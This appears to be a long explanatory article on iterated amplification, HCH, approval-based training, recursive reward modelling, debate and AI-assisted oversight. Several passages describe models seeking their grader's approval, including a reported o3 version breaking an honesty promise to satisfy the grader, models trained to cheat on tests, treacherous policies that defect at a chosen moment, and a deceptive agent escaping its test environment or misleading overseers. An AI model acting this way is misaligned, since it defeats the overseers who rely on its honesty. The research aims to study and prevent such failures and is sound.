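Defenders reply that people can work in relay, each making partial progress, writing it down and asking the next to continue. Zhu argues that this could achieve a great deal, and offers guesses about how long someone who knew only arithmetic would need to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. If someone with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years, and each drop of 20 points makes a person a hundred times slower, someone with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. A large enough tree could supply that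 much thinking.

The scheme is weakest where one person hands work over to another. Two billion years of one person's experience differs from the same total split into short sessions, unless the notes passed along preserve what each person has learned. Notes can preserve a proof, but probably not fluency in calculus. Strong HCH helps by allowing much longer notes, though someone still has to absorb them in the time available.

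In Zhu's account of Christiano's aims, users should expect the system to reason in ways they approve of, but not to think like them or reach all the same conclusions. This makes HCH easier to defend as a source of safe assistance, but it is a weaker claim than Christiano's original one about enlightened judgment.

#### Well-meaning people with a bad method

The people in the tree can also use a bad method, by accident or on purpose. Saunders gives an example of an innocent mistake. To decide what to do for a user, someone asks, "What are the user's values?" and then, "What action is best according to these values?" The resulting action is optimised for a rough model of the user's values, the kind of proxy that IDA was supposed to avoid. The method is not corrigible, because the user has no chance to correct the model before the system acts on it.

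Saunders therefore thinks the good intentions of the people in the tree are not enough to make HCH safe. He compares three pictures of it. In the first, a worker named Bob receives questions through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and splits them up as he sees fit. The argument for safety is that Bob means well, thinks like a human and writes messages that others can monitor. Saunders doubts this would be enough as the tree grew, because people like Bob might hand control to an unsafe process without realising it.

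In the second picture, a team of AI safety researchers led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions, with the subquestions for each and a rule for combining the replies. This table replaces Bob. In the third, Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions safely, tests it on many people and trains Bob to follow it. Bob is in effect a compressed version of the table, much as a trained translator replaces an impossibly long list of translated sentences. In both cases, the tree's safety comes mainly from the team's preparation.

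This is a serious answer to the worry about bad methods, but it gives up part of what made HCH attractive. Supporters had hoped that an AI could learn good reasoning from people, so that researchers wouldn't have to find and solve every important problem of reasoning in advance. A commenter objected that Alice's team seems to have to do that anyway. Saunders partly agreed. He added that Bob could still notice a typo that would defeat the table, and that the team could build in many extra checks, but low-bandwidth oversight would limit what Bob could notice.

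The choice of H matters even if the method is sound. HCH inherits H's judgment about when to withhold information from users or mislead them for their own good, so users should expect the same treatment from HCH as from H, even if they object to it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) that he could find no single consistent version of the whole scheme that worked. Christiano's replies seemed to him to answer one objection while worsening other difficulties. The debate about HCH gives this complaint some support. Restricting what people read protects them from harmful arguments but removes the context and common sense that were a reason to put humans in the tree, and banning computations that nobody understands removes the strategy used in the proofs of HCH's power.

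## Learning from the amplified overseer by imitation or by approval

HCH is the limit of IDA only if each new model copies the amplified overseer's answers. Christiano and Ought came to favour a distillation step in which the overseer instead rates the model's own answers. This changes the limit, which no longer consists only of humans.

Both versions use the same group, Amp(M), which is a human H who can consult the current model M. Suppose question Q asks when a client should hold a weekly team meeting. In imitative amplification, H and the copies of M work out their own answer, A*, say Tuesday at 10. Training then reduces the distance between M's answer and theirs. A standard measure of that distance is

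loss = −log M(A* | Q)

where M(A* | Q) is the probability that M gives to A*. If M gave Tuesday at 10 a probability of 5%, the loss is about 3, and training raises that probability. Wednesday at 9 might suit everyone equally well, but M gets no credit for it.

In approval-based amplification, M answers first. Suppose its answer, A, is Wednesday at 9. H then considers a second question with M's help:

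r = Amp(M)("How good is answer A to question Q?")

H might ask M whether anyone travels on Wednesdays, and then give its answer a rating r of 0.9 out of 1. Training makes highly rated answers more likely. We can't directly calculate how H's rating would change with M's weights, so this step needs reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning is simple and "myopic", because each answer is rated immediately and M isn't rewarded for setting up better ratings later.

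A recent method called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies the same idea to agents. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed how MONA trains each action on a human's sense of whether that action is generally good. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking (scoring well in unintended ways) that takes several steps to set up. But myopic training still rewards a model for making a single answer look better than it is.

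### A guarantee for imitation

An imitator that usually acts like its demonstrator can still end up in a situation the demonstrator would never have reached, because one early mistake can change everything that follows. Earlier theory dealt with this by assuming that the task restarts, which clears the effects of past mistakes. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proved a guarantee for tasks that never restart.

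Their imitator has a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following, each with a prior weight. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it does the following:

1. It keeps a top set of policies. A policy belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every policy ranked above it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it.
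3. It uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to act instead.

Suppose two policies remain in the top set. One goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, while the other goes each way half the time. The imitator then goes left 50% of the time, goes right 30% and asks for help the other 20%.

The proof assumes that the demonstrator's true policy is on the list. The main safety result also needs the setting to be "fair", meaning that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts differently depending on which of the two chose an action. Let w be the prior weight of the true policy and N the number of possible actions. The true policy then stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If θ is the probability of asking for help at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

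s = N α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

This sum is finite, so requests for help must become rarer. The last theorem concerns bad events. Let p be the probability that some event happens within t steps if the demonstrator does all the acting. If the imitator runs instead, the probability that the event happens while the true policy stays in the top set is at most

t²s / (log X − 3 log log(1 + X^(1/3)))³, where X = t²s / 27p

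This bound goes to zero as p does, so events the demonstrator would almost never cause are also unlikely under the imitator. But the bound is extremely loose. With two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and a thousand steps, it falls below 1 only if p is far smaller than 10^−100,000.

The imitator did much better than this in a toy simulation. It took over restaurant recommendations for three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The list contained about half a million policies. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit.

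#### When the demonstrator is an amplified model

In IDA, the demonstrator would be Amp(M). The theorem compares an imitator only with its own demonstrator, so if H and the copies of M are fairly likely to do something harmful, the imitator may be too. It also doesn't cover errors that build up over rounds as each imitator becomes part of the next demonstrator.

If H consults the imitator while it is still learning, the fairness assumption fails. The imitator learns only from actions the demonstrator chose, so its advice to H depends on who chose the earlier actions. Designers could avoid this by freezing H's helper for a whole round, but they would then need a separate guarantee for each round.

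The list of policies must also include one that describes a human working with several copies of the previous model. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unrealistic to assume that the true policy is on the list, even for ordinary demonstrators. A more complicated demonstrator also raises the bound on requests for help. If each extra bit of description halves a policy's prior weight, and the designers lower α in proportion to w, one more bit multiplies the bound by about 16.

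Cohen presented the result online in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). Christiano, who had proposed HCH, commented that a method like this might produce a faithful simulation of HCH if computing power were no obstacle. He didn't think this would solve alignment, because by then he considered HCH itself "probably not aligned". Hubinger's view of HCH is more favourable.

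Christiano was also worried about policies that behave well until a chosen moment. If the simplest policies of this kind take 100 fewer bits to describe than the true policy, around 2¹⁰⁰ of them could be simpler than it. Cohen replied that a treacherous policy has to work out both the honest action and when to deviate from it, so the honest policy should be simpler. Christiano answered that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it.

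Hubinger's doubts were about how developers train models in practice. Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, produces a single network rather than a ranked list of candidates. Training several networks may not help much, because networks from the same process tend to make the same mistakes. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, was more hopeful that agreement within a population of networks could indicate when to ask for help.

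Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced learner trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including one from Christiano and one from Hubinger and colleagues. Their defense of imitation supports the first round of IDA more directly than later rounds, in which the model imitates a group that includes other models.

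### The capacity problem

The theorem assumes that the imitator can copy its demonstrator. In an essay reproduced as Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano discusses what happens when it can't. In his example, a human shows a robot how to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and knocks over the pile the other 5% of the time. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the human does.

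The robot should stack the blocks slowly, but its best imitation of the human is to fail every time. Its behaviour then matches the human's 5% of the time, whereas slow stacking never does, because the human never stacks slowly. Failing also gives the lower Kullback–Leibler divergence from the robot's behaviour to the human's, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence is about 3 if the robot always fails and infinite if it ever stacks slowly. The logarithmic loss used for the team meeting can't rank the robot's options, because it is infinite whatever the robot does.

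Christiano was thinking mainly of imitating an amplified overseer. Each round of IDA strengthens the overseer, so a model of fixed size must eventually fall behind. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, remained far weaker than the full program it learned from. A language model that can't reproduce its overseer's reasoning might still copy the overseer's tone, formatting and occasional mistakes. An approximate answer with a warning would often be more useful, but an overseer who can work out the exact answer has no reason to give an approximate one.

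A better measure of distance could solve the problem for blocks by treating slow stacking as close to fast stacking. Nobody has a comparably good measure for written answers. The overseer could also adapt to the model by making the tasks harder until the model stops learning, then trying another approach. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a related idea as a game in which the demonstrator and the learner cooperate against an opponent who tries to tell them apart. A cooperative demonstrator could stack the blocks slowly so that the robot can copy it.

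Christiano thought it worth trying to repair direct imitation, but he also called maximisation a sensible response, and the only one people really understood at the time. A person could rate how well the robot's action achieves what the demonstration was meant to achieve. Slow stacking would get a high rating and knocking over the pile a low one. A small model still can't match its overseer, but it can learn from the ratings which of the answers it can produce are better.

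### The case for approval

People can often recognise a good proof or design that they couldn't have produced themselves. If this is generally true, approval-based amplification could go beyond HCH, because M can produce ideas that no human in the tree would have had. Hubinger adds that ratings might make training more efficient by carrying more information than a simple distance, though he notes that a distance computed by a strong language model could be informative too.

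The idea of training on approval predates IDA. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent that takes whichever actions its overseer would rate most highly. The overseer can hypothetically spend much longer on each decision than the agent does, with many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Earlier agents can advise the overseer or rate their successors themselves. *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* treats approval-directed agents and IDA as separate foundations of Christiano's programme, so doubts about IDA's loop don't automatically apply to the agents.

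In an email discussion that another participant later summarised, Christiano and Saunders explained why they were moving towards approval. Christiano's main reason was the capacity problem. Saunders thought that approval-based amplification could also be outer aligned, but had yet to give the others a full argument for this. He also found it easier to test with people, because of the size of the trees that tasks require and because experts could see the whole tree, as in Ought's reading-comprehension experiments. Even so, he leaned towards using imitation wherever it would work.

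Training a model to please an overseer can teach it to exploit the overseer's weaknesses. Christiano replied that designers have to fix those weaknesses anyway, because searching many options for the highest-rated one is too useful to give up, and a competitive system would need to do it after training as well. Imitative amplification also amplifies whatever optimisation the individual humans do. His critic answered that a search run by the overseer is likely to be safer than one run by the training process. The overseer knows the situation and can decide how many options to consider and which to leave out, whereas the designers must set the limits of a training process in advance.

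### The limit of approval-based amplification

With perfect training, each new model satisfies

M[n+1](Q) = the answer to Q that H, consulting M[n], rates highest.

If M[0] is useless, H is effectively working alone, so M[1] gives the answers that an unaided human rates highest. M[2] gives the answers that H rates highest after consulting M[1], and so on. In the resulting tree, every H consults models that maximise the approval of another H further down. Hubinger points out that this tree is generally not HCH. It also isn't a model that gives the answers HCH would approve of most.

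Suppose M[2] drafts a contract, and H asks M[1] whether clause 12 contains a loophole. If M[1] had learned by imitation, it would reply as H would after reading the clause. An approval-maximising M[1] gives the reply an unaided human would rate highest, which is the correct one only if that person can recognise it as correct. A confident explanation of why the clause is safe might get a higher rating than an admission of uncertainty. H might then approve a bad contract, and training would push M[2] to produce more like it.

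The argument that HCH is aligned relied on humans doing all the optimisation. In the approval tree, each model also selects, from all possible answers, the one that a particular person with particular helpers will rate highest. Nobody can say in general what those answers will be like. Each model has a different overseer, so an argument about one level need not apply to the next. Hubinger therefore thinks a guarantee of outer alignment would be very difficult to produce. He also warns that persuasive but bad ideas could make the system less useful. People would probably notice the problem if the flaws soon became obvious, but if the flaws take a very long time to appear, approval-based training might at first look much better than it is.

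The contrast is weaker if people in HCH run the same kind of search. One participant in the debate argued that imitative amplification belongs in the same class as approval unless the instructions forbid people to search for the text that will win the most approval. He preferred imitation for problems that people can solve without such a search, but suspected that many problems require one, such as finding better ways to split up questions than people already use. Approval could also be restricted, either by automatic checks that discard answers outside a class known to be safe or by a sceptical judge who rejects anything they don't understand. Either would probably also exclude some of the unfamiliar ideas that make approval attractive.

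#### Rating by distance

One way of rating answers brings HCH back. H first works out an answer with M's help, before seeing the model's proposal, and then rates the proposal by how close it is:

r(A) = −distance(A, Amp(M)(Q))

The answer A = Amp(M)(Q) gets the highest rating, so a perfectly trained model gives exactly that answer. Then M[n+1] = Amp(M[n]) holds in every round, as in imitative amplification, and the limit is HCH. Hubinger's complexity proofs used the same rule.

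In practice, H has to read the model's answer to judge the distance, and a persuasive answer could change H's mind about what counts as close. A program could measure the distance instead, but that is imitation again. The rule also removes much of the reason for using approval, because an idea better than anything H would have thought of gets a low rating for being different. A human judge might still help with the capacity problem by recognising that slow stacking is close to fast stacking in the way that matters.

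### Evidence that models learn to please their grader

A model that tries to please its grader is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers intend, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders.

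They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of programming and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy got documents with these preferences swapped. If R is the rate at which a copy uses the first style, the measure of reward-seeking is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers it, users don't) − logit R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

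where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to describe both preferences, because a model told only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing. As a check, the researchers applied the method to three models that they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

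They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. When the preferences were swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. The corresponding figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. In the units of Δ, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 in the earlier version to 4.2 in the late one.

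Programming style showed the same trend on average across 14 sets of tasks. The tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while preferences between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little. In a separate test on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the ordinary model shifted towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

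This directly supports one premise of the case against approval, that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

The results apply only partly to IDA. In o3's training, the grader was not a human with a team of AI helpers, and the tests deliberately made what the grader rewards conflict with what users or developers want. Approval-based amplification is meant to make pleasing the grader the same as doing what people want. To the extent that it succeeds, reward-seeking would do little harm during training. Reward-seeking becomes dangerous when the amplified overseer makes a mistake that M can predict, or when M expects no rating or a different judge.

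This is more serious because M later helps H rate other answers. If M's advice is designed to win approval, the next round's ratings will be less reliable. The experiments involved no repeated rounds and no overseer that became stronger as the model improved, so it is unknown whether amplification would keep up with the growing tendency to seek reward. The experiments also didn't compare reinforcement learning with imitation of the same overseer, which would be the most useful test for choosing between the two distillation steps.

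### Mixing imitation with reinforcement learning

Christiano suggested a compromise in which reinforcement learning improves the model, but a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from an attempted imitation of the overseer. He thought such methods might be helpful but tricky. Hubinger analyses two more elaborate mixtures, both of which also have Amp(M) check for dangerous behaviour during training.

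The first is amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement learning objective. M learns to imitate Amp(M), and also earns a reward when H, using M's answers, does well at some task. Leaving out the safety check, training minimises

distance(M, Amp(M)) − λ · (reward earned by Amp(M))

where λ sets the importance of the reward. If the designers gradually reduce λ to zero, the limit is HCH. If they let the reward dominate, the limit is whatever behaviour earns the most reward, which is usually much harder to predict. They could also maximise the reward while keeping M within a fixed distance of HCH. The safety of that option would depend on how they measure the distance and on whether small departures from HCH are harmless.

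The reward gives M more to learn from than imitation alone, especially on long tasks where it is hard to tell which step led to success. It also encourages M to present information clearly, because M gets no reward if H can't use its answers. But an answer that tricks H into doing the right thing gets the same reward. Planning for later rewards also makes it harder to verify that M is myopic. Reducing λ to zero at the end may remove these incentives, but unless HCH could perform the task in a similar way, M will lose the skills it learned.

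In the second mixture, amplification alongside reinforcement learning, the designers train two models. One, an agent π, learns to maximize reward in some environment. The other, M, learns to imitate Amp(M) and to give H the information needed to predict π's actions and the environment's responses. After training, the designers discard π and deploy M.

This arrangement lets π learn with few restrictions and then transfers its knowledge to a model that developers may find easier to trust. M's additional objective is only to help H make good predictions, so M can remain myopic. If HCH could predict both π and the environment perfectly, the prediction and imitation objectives would not conflict, and HCH would still be the limit even if the prediction objective were never phased out. However, M may have difficulty predicting an agent that plans far ahead without itself learning to plan ahead.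 Developers also have to train two models, and M might struggle to keep up with π.

Discarding π doesn't remove the risk it poses during training. A capable, deceptive agent could escape from its test environment or choose its actions to influence what M learns. Amp(M) therefore has to recognise that π is dangerous while M is still learning to explain what π does.

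## Recursive reward modelling and combinations with debate

In approval-based amplification, a human rates one answer at a time. Some tasks are hard to judge before they are finished, and a person working alone may not have time to judge the finished result either. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling for such tasks, in which agents from earlier rounds help a person evaluate the next agent's work.

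Ordinary reward modelling uses two networks, an agent and a reward model. A user gives feedback on the agent's results, the reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent learns by reinforcement to earn a high predicted reward. The user has to recognise a good result but doesn't need to know which actions led to it. The two networks should train together. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which a new agent was trained against a frozen reward model, and its predicted score rose while its real score collapsed.

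### Judging a novel with helpers

Suppose the agent's task is to write a fantasy novel. The user would have to read a whole book to give one rating, and reinforcement learning needs many ratings. With recursive reward modelling, training would go roughly like this:

1. The user trains helper agents, A[1], on smaller jobs, such as summarising the plot, checking spelling and grammar, describing how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. The user judges this work unaided.
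2. A new agent, A[2], writes a novel.
3. The helpers report on it, and the user combines their reports into a rating.
4. A reward model learns to predict such ratings, and A[2] learns to write novels that score well.

A[2] can then help the user evaluate a more general agent, A[3], and so on. Each helper's job is easier than writing a novel because it covers one aspect of the book and requires much less text. A plot summary may still be hard to check against a long book, so the user might need more helpers to evaluate it. Later work on book summarisation took up this problem.

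The user together with A[k−1] is an amplified overseer, and reward modelling is the distillation step. Leike and colleagues therefore call their scheme an instance of iterated amplification. While developing recursive reward modelling, they had thought of amplification as something quite different, and Christiano believed they had arrived at their scheme mostly independently.

Leike and colleagues saw the main difference between recursive reward modelling and IDA in what the human provides. In the 2018 IDA experiments, the model learned from an overseer who split each question and combined the replies. For example, to estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, an expert might ask about the population, how many pineapples each person eats and how long shops store them. In recursive reward modelling, the user only evaluates the outcome and doesn't have to demonstrate the reasoning.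 Leike and colleagues expected imitation of expert reasoning to be easier to interpret and trust, but thought it might be too costly to compete if the expert reasons badly.

### What the recursion assumes

Leike and colleagues base the scheme on the assumptions that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough from feedback and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no question, since checking the answer is as hard as finding it. They reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

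The helpers' tasks must also be simpler and narrower than the task they help to evaluate. Otherwise the recursion never reaches tasks that a person can evaluate alone.

The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks for plagiarism, A[2] might fill its novel with passages from other books and still get excellent ratings for prose. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of things to check while another looks for omissions. This works only if the second agent notices what the first missed.

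If reward modelling produces aligned agents and errors don't grow from level to level, an induction like Cotra's shows that the whole hierarchy is aligned. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by A[k−1] cause larger ones in A[k] or training can dampen them. They call their proposal a research direction and say that carrying it out would not guarantee alignment.

Hubinger thinks it is very unclear whether the limit of recursive reward modelling is aligned. Like the limit of approval-based amplification, it is a tree of humans and optimising models, but these models can plan over a whole task. They might find long-term strategies that step-by-step approval would never reward. They might also value the final output differently from one another and compete for control of it, which would make the system both less useful and less safe.

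### Debate follows one path through the tree

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two copies of a model give answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge picks a winner, and training rewards each copy for winning. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate.

One of the paper's examples is counting primes. Suppose someone asks how many there are below 16. The right answer is six, but one debater, Alice, says seven. The rules require her to divide her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Her opponent, Bob, challenges the second claim. Alice now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again challenges the second claim. Two more challenges leave Alice claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can easily check.

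The judge has done a few additions and tested one number out of 16. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, Bob would need only 100 challenges. An amplification tree for the same question has a branch for every number, and its total is right only if the branches contain no errors or their errors cancel. A debate follows only the branches where the two sides disagree. The result of that single path is evidence about the whole tree, because Bob would have challenged a different branch if he had a better objection there.

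Debate makes it easier to cover everything that needs checking, because an opponent has a reason to look for the most damaging flaw, while a user who relies on helpers has to decide what the helpers should check. A critic of the novel might point to one plot hole, and the author might reply that chapter 12 explains it.

Debates can also be shallower than amplification trees. A tree needs ten levels to find the best of 1,024 holiday destinations by comparing pairs. In a debate, Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage by training the model that asks subquestions to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

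In debate, optimal play is claimed to make both sides try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. This assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Amplification similarly assumes that lying is harder than asking questions that expose the lie. Irving and Christiano thought the two schemes were so closely related that they would probably either both work or both fail.

The first debate experiment used images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw only six pixels was right 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it. This is encouraging, but arguments can mislead a person in ways that pixels can't mislead a classifier. The early theory also assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes that assumption for problems that have a suitable debate protocol. The side arguing for the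 correct answer then has the higher expected payoff even if its computing time is limited.

An honest debater could still lose in front of a human judge. Hubinger points out that some positions may be harder to defend regardless of whether they are true, perhaps because the argument has more parts. A dishonest debater might also hide an error in an argument too large to search. During training, the second debater often has to defend an answer it doesn't believe, which makes it hard to rule out deception in general. *Empirical Progress on Debate* adds that it is unclear how a judge should choose between two wrong answers so that training moves the model in the right direction. Solving this might take far more human effort and computing power.

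### Hubinger's hybrid

Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate* uses debate to supply the reward in amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement learning objective. The debaters are copies of Amp(M), the human working with M. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Choose a question Q.
2. Ask Amp(M) for the next argument, including its view of the answer. Add this to the history, with a record of how Amp(M) produced it.
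3. Ask Amp(M) whether the argument is a sufficient answer. If not, return to step 2 and let the other side speak.
4. When the debate ends, decide whether the odd-numbered or even-numbered arguments were more helpful.
5. Train M on a reward for the winning side, the distance between M's replies and those of Amp(M), and a penalty for signs of catastrophic behaviour.

The debate reward is meant to help where imitation is not enough. It can favour a useful argument that Amp(M) would not have produced, or the best answer a small model can give when it can't copy its overseer. The debaters can also inspect each other's internal workings for deception.

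The hybrid includes imitation to keep the limit understandable. The limit is HCH if every debate stops after one argument, or if the designers phase out the debate reward. The hybrid therefore has about the same claim to outer alignment as imitative amplification, and likewise assumes that HCH is aligned. Hubinger considers its inner alignment "still quite questionable" and thinks it would depend heavily on the tools available for inspecting models.

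One commenter doubted that the hybrid would keep the benefits of debate, because the humans between the models and the judge aren't playing to win. Suppose M advises someone on rock-paper-scissors who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. To make the person play each move equally often, M should recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. The best advice differs from the best play, so M can't both give that advice and imitate the person's play. Hubinger replied that he mainly wanted the process to end in amplification, and that M and Amp(M) should become nearly the same in the limit. That answers the objection only for the end of training, and the debate reward matters most before then.

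### Do AI critiques help people judge?

All these schemes depend on AI assistance making human judgments more accurate. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), where people looked for flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some of them also saw eight critiques by a model trained to both write and criticise summaries. People with this assistance found about 50% more flaws than people without it. When the writer of a summary had deliberately planted a flaw, they found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without assistance. The writers considered a similar proportion of the criticisms valid, 71% with assistance and 73% without.

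Saunders and colleagues found a less favourable result when they compared how well models could tell good summaries from bad ones with how well they could explain the flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between the two abilities did not clearly narrow. This means a model used as a helper can recognise a bad answer and still fail to explain to its user what is wrong with it.

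Critiques may need to be critiqued too. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested critiques of critiques with 32 annotators. Each critic read two answers to a question and gave their own answer. At the next level, a critic read both answers and two such critiques, and so on. The table shows results on 64 mathematics questions from Chinese university entrance exams. The last column gives the accuracy of a majority vote at each level, using about as much total effort as one third-level critique.

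| Level | Individual accuracy | Accuracy with equal effort |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3% | 85.9% |
| Critique | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Critique of critiques | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| Third-level critique | 93.8% | 93.8% |

Individual accuracy rose by 27 points, but a vote among seven independent answers also achieved most of that gain. The recursive structure added about eight points, and the final level produced only two more correct answers than the one before it.

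The gains were less regular when people judged AI output. On harder mathematics problems, annotators alone scored 43.8% and the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.3%. Annotators who read two of the model's answers reached 68.8%, and those who also read two of its critiques reached 70.3%, so people could improve on a model that outperformed them. But a further level lowered their accuracy to 65.6%, and accuracy also fell at this level in two of the other three settings. Small models were poor critics of their own answers. When a 14-billion-parameter model saw one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right one only 55.5% of the time, and when both were wrong it almost never gave a right answer. Wen and colleagues used models that are now far behind the best, so these results may have little bearing on current critics.

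In a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual claims, unsafe plans and signs of deception. In one form of assistance, Anthropic's Sonnet suggested three possible answers. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the task into subtasks, completed those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time without assistance, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks.

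These averages don't show that people were less accurate with assistance where oversight matters most, on items the model got wrong. Their accuracy on Sonnet's errors was 36.7% without assistance and 20.6% with it, and on Gemini's errors it was 36.2% and 21.8%. People did better with assistance mainly when the model was already right. The study was observational, so it can't show that assistance caused these differences. If assistance did cause them, a reward model trained on assisted ratings could learn the helper's mistakes. Using another company's model as the helper might not prevent this, since Sonnet's errors were more closely correlated with Gemini's (0.60) than with people's (0.41).

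Leike and colleagues' second example was an agent that writes research papers while another agent helps to review them. Conferences now use AI to review papers written by humans. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 46.6% of committee members and chairs agreed that an AI review found problems a human would have struggled to catch. But 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% reported that it changed their evaluation. The survey recorded opinions about usefulness and did not independently check whether the reviews were right.

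*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small test in which four people used the same AI critique to rate a paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. They could have agreed more closely because they had better evidence, or because the shared critique directed their attention to the same points. The AI rated its own critique 8 and found no faults in it.

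### Amplified oversight at Google DeepMind

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) made assisted evaluation part of Google DeepMind's safety plan under the name "amplified oversight". They see no fundamental barrier to AI exceeding human ability and treat such systems as a serious possibility, so their plan doesn't rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems. One failure they want to prevent is an AI confidently giving an answer it knows is wrong, without human overseers detecting the error.

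Amplified oversight is the first of three steps in training an aligned model. Developers then use the improved judgments to guide the model's behaviour, and work out which tasks need oversight for the model to behave well in new situations. If training fails, monitoring and access controls designed as if the model were an untrusted insider should limit the harm. Shah and colleagues warn that training on a monitor's verdicts might teach the model to hide bad behaviour, so developers may need to avoid using some of their AI evaluators in training.

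The plan makes a more modest claim than Leike and colleagues' induction because it doesn't require the same method to work for arbitrarily capable systems. It assumes that capabilities will not jump suddenly relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, so developers can test each method as models improve and correct it when it fails. It still depends on finding forms of assistance that help people catch a model's errors.

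Rishub Jain, a core contributor to the plan, later led the study of 416 raters, which also measured how much oversight could improve. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items. A perfect rule for choosing between its answer and the answer of unassisted people would have reached 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for making that choice based on how confident the model and the raters were. On average, even the best rule for each combination of task and method did slightly worse than relying on the model or the raters alone, whichever was more accurate.

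## Self-improving language models that drop the human overseer

Recursive reward modelling and debate use AI to help a person judge, but the variant of IDA most widely used in practice today leaves that person out. A language model first uses more computation to get better answers. It can, for example, reason for longer, criticise its own drafts, choose among many attempts or, in recursive language models, call itself on parts of a long input. The same model or a new one then learns to produce those answers directly. People still choose the questions and design the training, but Amp(M) now consists of M with more computation and, usually, a rule for deciding which outputs to keep, without H.

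### Distilling inference round by round

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 solve harder problems when they generate more text before answering, but this requires extra computation for every question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what would happen if AI companies used that extra computation during training instead. By his rule of thumb, using ten times as much computation per answer helps about as much as using five times as much in pre-training, so a hundredfold increase would help about as much as 25 times as much pre-training.

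In the simplest version, a reasoning model writes training data for the next base model. It could produce proofs and programs until some pass a check, or edit essays several times and keep only the best. Ord thinks this would mainly let companies resume scaling up pre-training, which reports at the time said was stalling. He sees more potential in repeating the following steps:

1. Start with M[0], a model such as GPT-4o that answers without hidden reasoning.
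2. Build an amplified system that calls M[0] many times to reason at length before it answers.
3. Train M[1] to give the amplified system's final answers without the reasoning.
4. Amplify M[1] in the same way and continue.

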